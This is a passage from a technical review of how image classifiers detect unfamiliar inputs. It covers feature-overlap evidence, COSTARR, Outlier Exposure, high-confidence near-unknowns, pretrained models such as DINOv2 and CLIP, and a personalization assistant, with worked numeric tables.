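Their argument starts with features that are positive when a certain pattern is present and zero otherwise. An object with few of the familiar patterns then has low logits. In the invented example below, three features each have a weight of 1 in the logit for "dog":

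| Image | Fur | Snout | Floppy ears | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Dog half hidden by a sofa | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A threshold of 5 correctly rejects the bus. The bus's wheels play no part in this, because the network has no feature for them. The same threshold wrongly accepts the cat, which shares enough features with a dog, and wrongly rejects the hidden dog, which belongs to a known class.

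Some of the evidence is that new classes produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, as several research groups had found. Dietterich and Guyer found that the vectors were shorter because fewer features responded strongly. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten features above a value of 1, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

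For a more direct test, they trained a network on eight kinds of object from PASCAL VOC, including birds, boats and trains, and kept seven others as unknowns, including cats, cars and sofas. The dataset includes object outlines, so they could heavily blur an object without changing its background. If a feature's activation falls when the object is blurred, the feature must respond to something in the object. They measured how much each kind of feature lowered the highest logit on images of unknown classes, compared with its average contribution on images of known classes.

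For the unknown image whose maximum logit was lowest, positively weighted features that respond to the presence of a familiar pattern lowered the logit by 6.2. Negatively weighted features that respond to the absence of a pattern lowered it by a further 1.1. The two remaining groups together accounted for less than 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. In the unknown images that were hardest to detect, these features contributed more to the logit than in the average known image.

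This is good evidence for how the highest logit works in that network, but weaker evidence about what the network could detect with another score. Blurring leaves an object's outline intact, so the test may miss features that respond to shape. The test also classifies features by their response to known objects, so it is poorly suited to finding features that respond only to new ones.

### Information that the final layer ignores

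Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that some signs of novelty reach the feature vector but have no effect on the logits. In the final layer, each class has small weights for features that are useful only for other classes. An unfamiliar object may produce unusual values in those features, which the small weights then remove from the sum.

In the example with shapes, suppose a network has kept both properties, so that a red square has the feature vector (3, 0) and a blue square has (3, 4). If the weights for "square" are (1, 0), both logits are 3. Rabinowitz and colleagues multiply the feature vector by the weights, feature by feature, and append the result to the original vector, which gives (3, 0, 3, 0) for the red square and (3, 4, 3, 0) for the blue one. They then take the cosine of the angle between this longer vector and the average for the predicted class, and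 rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The red square scores 1 and the blue one 0.86. The final score is this similarity times the rescaled highest logit.

The paper illustrates the effect with one ImageNet class in a large vision transformer. Known images of the class had an average logit of 8.96, and the unfamiliar NINCO images that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14. The new score averaged 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unfamiliar ones. The paper also reports better open-set recognition than earlier scores on five pretrained networks. The method can't help the first network in the earlier example, though, because that network had removed the colour before the final layer.

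Rabinowitz and colleagues also dispute that feature vectors of unknown classes are generally shorter than those of known classes. An earlier method, PostMax, did well on large pretrained networks by assuming that unknown classes have longer vectors. In published plots, some known classes have shorter vectors than the unknowns, while others have longer ones. The length measurements that support the familiarity hypothesis may therefore not hold for every network.

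### Uncertainty about the label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a separate objection to scores based on logits. These scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign, but a detector must determine whether any known label applies. A photograph with several known objects can have an uncertain label even though it is familiar. In the paper's tests, these scores distinguished such ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

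The opposite error occurs when an unfamiliar image has an obvious best label. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. On images labelled "striped" in the texture collection, large ImageNet networks did no better than chance. The images themselves may partly explain this result, since Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found a zebra, a known class, among them.

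Some developers train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. This doesn't help if all the networks discard the same information. Ten copies of the shape network trained with weight decay would all classify a blue square as a square. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about the network's weights. More generally, the paper points out that this uncertainty shrinks with more known-class examples, even though the number of possible unfamiliar classes stays the same.

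A model that learns to generate whole images may keep information that a classifier discards, but it can still fail to detect unfamiliar images. It estimates a probability density $p(x)$, and a low density could mark an image as unfamiliar. However, such models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to inaccurate density estimates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that even an exact density is the wrong quantity, because detection depends on how common an input is among unwanted data relative to known data.

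Its example uses numbers. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unwanted ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. We can calculate the AUROC for an accurate model of the known data and for a wrong one centred on −2:

| Model used as the score | Unwanted data around 2 | Unwanted data around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, centred on 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
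| Wrong, centred on −2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The wrong model does better in the first column because its error happens to shift it away from the unwanted data. In the second column, the same error ruins detection. The example shows that a better density model can be a worse detector, but a developer could exploit this only by knowing where the unwanted inputs lie. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about which unwanted distributions matter, no method can guarantee results better than chance.

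### Outlier Exposure in the same critique

Background examples could in principle make a network keep the missing features. To test this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, three with the ordinary loss and three with Outlier Exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of natural images, and had a weight of 0.5 in the loss. Each training step used 128 known images and 256 outliers.

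Outlier Exposure improved detection of unfamiliar inputs from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, and sets of house numbers, textures and scenes, but not from MNIST. The paper takes this failure as a sign that features that expose one kind of outlier may not expose another. MNIST is far from the known classes, so the failure also shows that near unknowns aren't the only ones that are hard to detect.

The paper tested how much accuracy on known classes fell in changed conditions, using two other collections with the same kinds of object and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A network that learns to score all classes about equally on a huge range of photographs apparently does the same for some unusual photographs of cats and trucks.

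Hendrycks and colleagues used the same weight and saw almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but they mostly added outliers to an already trained network. The later experiment trained with outliers from the start, so the loss on ordinary images may depend on the training procedure. Many papers on rejection don't report accuracy in changed conditions, so it is unclear how common the larger loss in those conditions is.

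A further experiment in the paper added a class for outliers. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the outlier class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. This is an extreme case because the network trained on only two kinds of outlier, and more variety had helped a lot in earlier experiments. Similarity was also judged from the class names, and "mouse" is related to "keyboard" because it is also the name of a computer device.

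### Near unknowns accepted with high confidence

Feature overlap should be most common for classes that closely resemble the known ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the result the "familiarity trap," in which a network confidently mistakes a very similar new category for a known one.

In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) measured these errors separately. Among the unknown images that a classifier gives a softmax score of at least 0.9, they counted how many the system accepts. These images matter in practice because a person may review uncertain cases but let confident ones through. The known classes were bird species, aircraft variants or 500 ImageNet classes, and the unknowns were similar classes from the same datasets. The classifier was a linear layer on top of DINOv2, a large vision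 transformer that had learned general features from web images without labels.

With the usual threshold on the softmax score, the system accepted 31.1% of all unknown aircraft and 86.9% of the high-confidence ones. Because that threshold was above 0.9, every accepted image was a high-confidence one, so high-confidence images must have made up about 36% of the unknown aircraft (31.1 ÷ 86.9). The same calculation gives about 37% for birds and 28% for ImageNet.

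Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, asks whether the predicted class has enough support from its training examples. It checks four things:

- whether the image lies close to training examples of that class
- whether it lies closer to them than to examples of any other class
- whether most of its nearest neighbours have the predicted label
- whether the mean of the class is clearly nearer than the next one

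The weakest of the four results counts, so a good result on one check can't make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A combines it with a measure like ViM's of how far the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the known data. The table shows the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted when all methods reject the same share of known images:

| Known classes | Known images rejected | Softmax score | ViM | EGUR-A |
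|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 84.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A does best in every row, but its lead over ViM is small, and for aircraft it rejects more than two thirds of the known images. The measure also disadvantages the softmax score, because it selects exactly the unknowns on which that score is most wrong. Over all unknown birds, the softmax score accepts 9.7% and EGUR-A accepts 11.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate unknowns whose features fully overlap with those of a known class.

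They also claim that stronger features can make the problem worse. The softmax threshold accepted 86.9% of high-confidence unknown aircraft with DINOv2 and 48.4% with a ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 system correctly labelled and accepted 10.1% of known aircraft, against 49.5% for DINOv2, so the two thresholds aren't comparable. At the stricter threshold in the table, DINOv2 accepted 32.6% of high-confidence unknowns and correctly labelled and accepted 29.5% of known aircraft, better than the ResNet-50 on both counts. The results show that many confident errors remain with stronger features, but they don't show that stronger features cause those errors.

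### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on many kinds of image should reduce feature overlap. A network first trained to distinguish dogs from cats, then to separate cats from trucks, may still have the features that identify a dog. In the example with shapes, pretraining on objects of many colours would make the network more likely to represent colour.

In an influential early study, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21K, the larger ImageNet collection, and then trained them on CIFAR-100. The AUROC for rejecting CIFAR-10 images rose from about 0.85 for the best earlier methods to more than 0.96. Plain Outlier Exposure had barely changed the result on this pair of datasets. With pretrained features, a single example image from each unwanted class raised the AUROC to about 0.987, though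 this figure concerns known unknowns because the examples came from the test classes.

Larger models have continued the trend, but errors remain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* repeated its oracle test on twelve networks of increasing size. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%. The error would be 5% if one in ten unwanted images had features indistinguishable from those of known images and the oracle separated the rest perfectly. The scores a developer could use in practice did worse than the oracle at every size, largely because of irrelevant features.

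Chen and colleagues' results show that the benefit depends on the subject. With DINOv2 features, ViM had an AUROC of 0.918 on hard ImageNet unknowns but only 0.653 on unknown aircraft. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Vaze and colleagues trained on aircraft variants reached 0.823 even on their harder aircraft unknowns. The two tests aren't identical, and Chen and colleagues trained only the final layer, leaving DINOv2's features unchanged. General features may not capture the small differences between aircraft variants until the model is trained on aircraft.

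### Giving a model the names of unwanted classes

Image-text models also let developers supply background information as class names. CLIP, the best-known early example, learned from captioned images to turn pictures and text into vectors, with each picture close to its description. A developer can build a classifier from class names alone by comparing a picture's vector with the vector of each name and applying softmax to the similarities. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan added the names of unwanted classes and rejected a picture if those names received most of the score. This method needs no images of the unwanted classes and no further training.

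Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "truck" and the developer adds "dog" as an unwanted name. The similarities below are invented, and softmax divides them by 0.01 first, which is typical of such models:

| Picture | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "truck" | Similarity to "dog" | Top known score without "dog" | Top known score with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
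| Fox | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.047 |
| Aeroplane | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

Adding the name "dog" lets the classifier reject dogs and, because they are similar, foxes, but it still labels aeroplanes as trucks. Names therefore have the same limitation as background images, because someone has to think of the unwanted kind or something close to it. Names are much easier to collect, so a developer can add thousands, but a longer list is more likely to include an unwanted name that describes a known object, as "kitten" would here. Names also can't separate two objects if the image part of the model gives them the same vector.

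### What counts as unseen after pretraining

A class can be missing from a classifier's known classes and its background examples but present in its pretraining data. Whether such a class counts as an unknown unknown depends partly on how the term is defined. The classifier has no label for the class and was not trained to reject it, but pretraining may have produced features that represent it well.

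*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, among 54 networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD generally rose with accuracy on the known classes. For some of the best networks, AUROC rose sharply with little change in accuracy. Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so they may have done better because they had already seen images like the unfamiliar ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan's result with CIFAR-10 raises the same question, since ImageNet-21K contains many animals and vehicles.

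With ImageNet-21K, a researcher can at least look up the classes. For a model pretrained on images from the web, it is rarely possible to establish that a common kind of object was absent. The cleanest figures for unseen kinds therefore come from networks trained on the standard ImageNet alone. The table compares one of these with two web-pretrained networks, all working with the 1,000 known classes and no unwanted names. It gives the percentage of unwanted images accepted when 95% of known ones pass, first for the softmax score and then for the highest logit:

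| Network | Earlier training | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 77.4 / 80.4 | 66.2 / 54.4 |
| CLIP, large | Web images with captions | 68.6 / 68.5 | 54.3 / 44.1 |
| DINOv2, largest | Web images | 56.2 / 44.8 | 48.0 / 34.4 |

The ResNet-50 had certainly not been trained on the ImageNet-OOD classes, and it accepted more than three quarters of those images. The web-pretrained networks did better but still accepted about half or more with the softmax score. They may have done better because they had better general features, because they had already been exposed to the test classes, or both. They are also larger networks with a different design. These comparisons don't measure how often a web-scale model accepts images of classes that were absent from its pretraining data and whose names it was never given.

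Language models raise the same issue, but the paper's test of one is hard to interpret. BART, a pretrained language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar sentence pairs, it also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from the SNLI dataset, about the same as if the scores were random. But SNLI has the same task and labels, using sentences from image captions, so accepting its pairs may be the right decision. A second dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia and is a better example of unwanted input. According to the paper's table, BART accepted 83% to 88% of these pairs, but the figure in the text is more than 92%.

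*TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has to recognise individual objects rather than kinds of object. It must identify a user's own belongings and pets, such as a particular yellow puppy, and notice when a new one appears. The assistant stores descriptions and images of each in a memory. For a new picture, it retrieves the most similar entries, giving more weight to recent ones, and a multimodal language model, which processes both images and text, decides whether the picture matches one of them or shows something new.

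Both errors have lasting effects. If the assistant mistakes a new puppy for the old one, it adds false information to the old one's record. If it mistakes the old puppy for a new one, it splits the record in two, so Hong and colleagues have it periodically compare all records and merge those that belong together. Because puppies are already familiar to the model, this kind of test measures whether it can tell individuals of a familiar kind apart, which is a different ability from recognising that an object belongs to no kind it has met.
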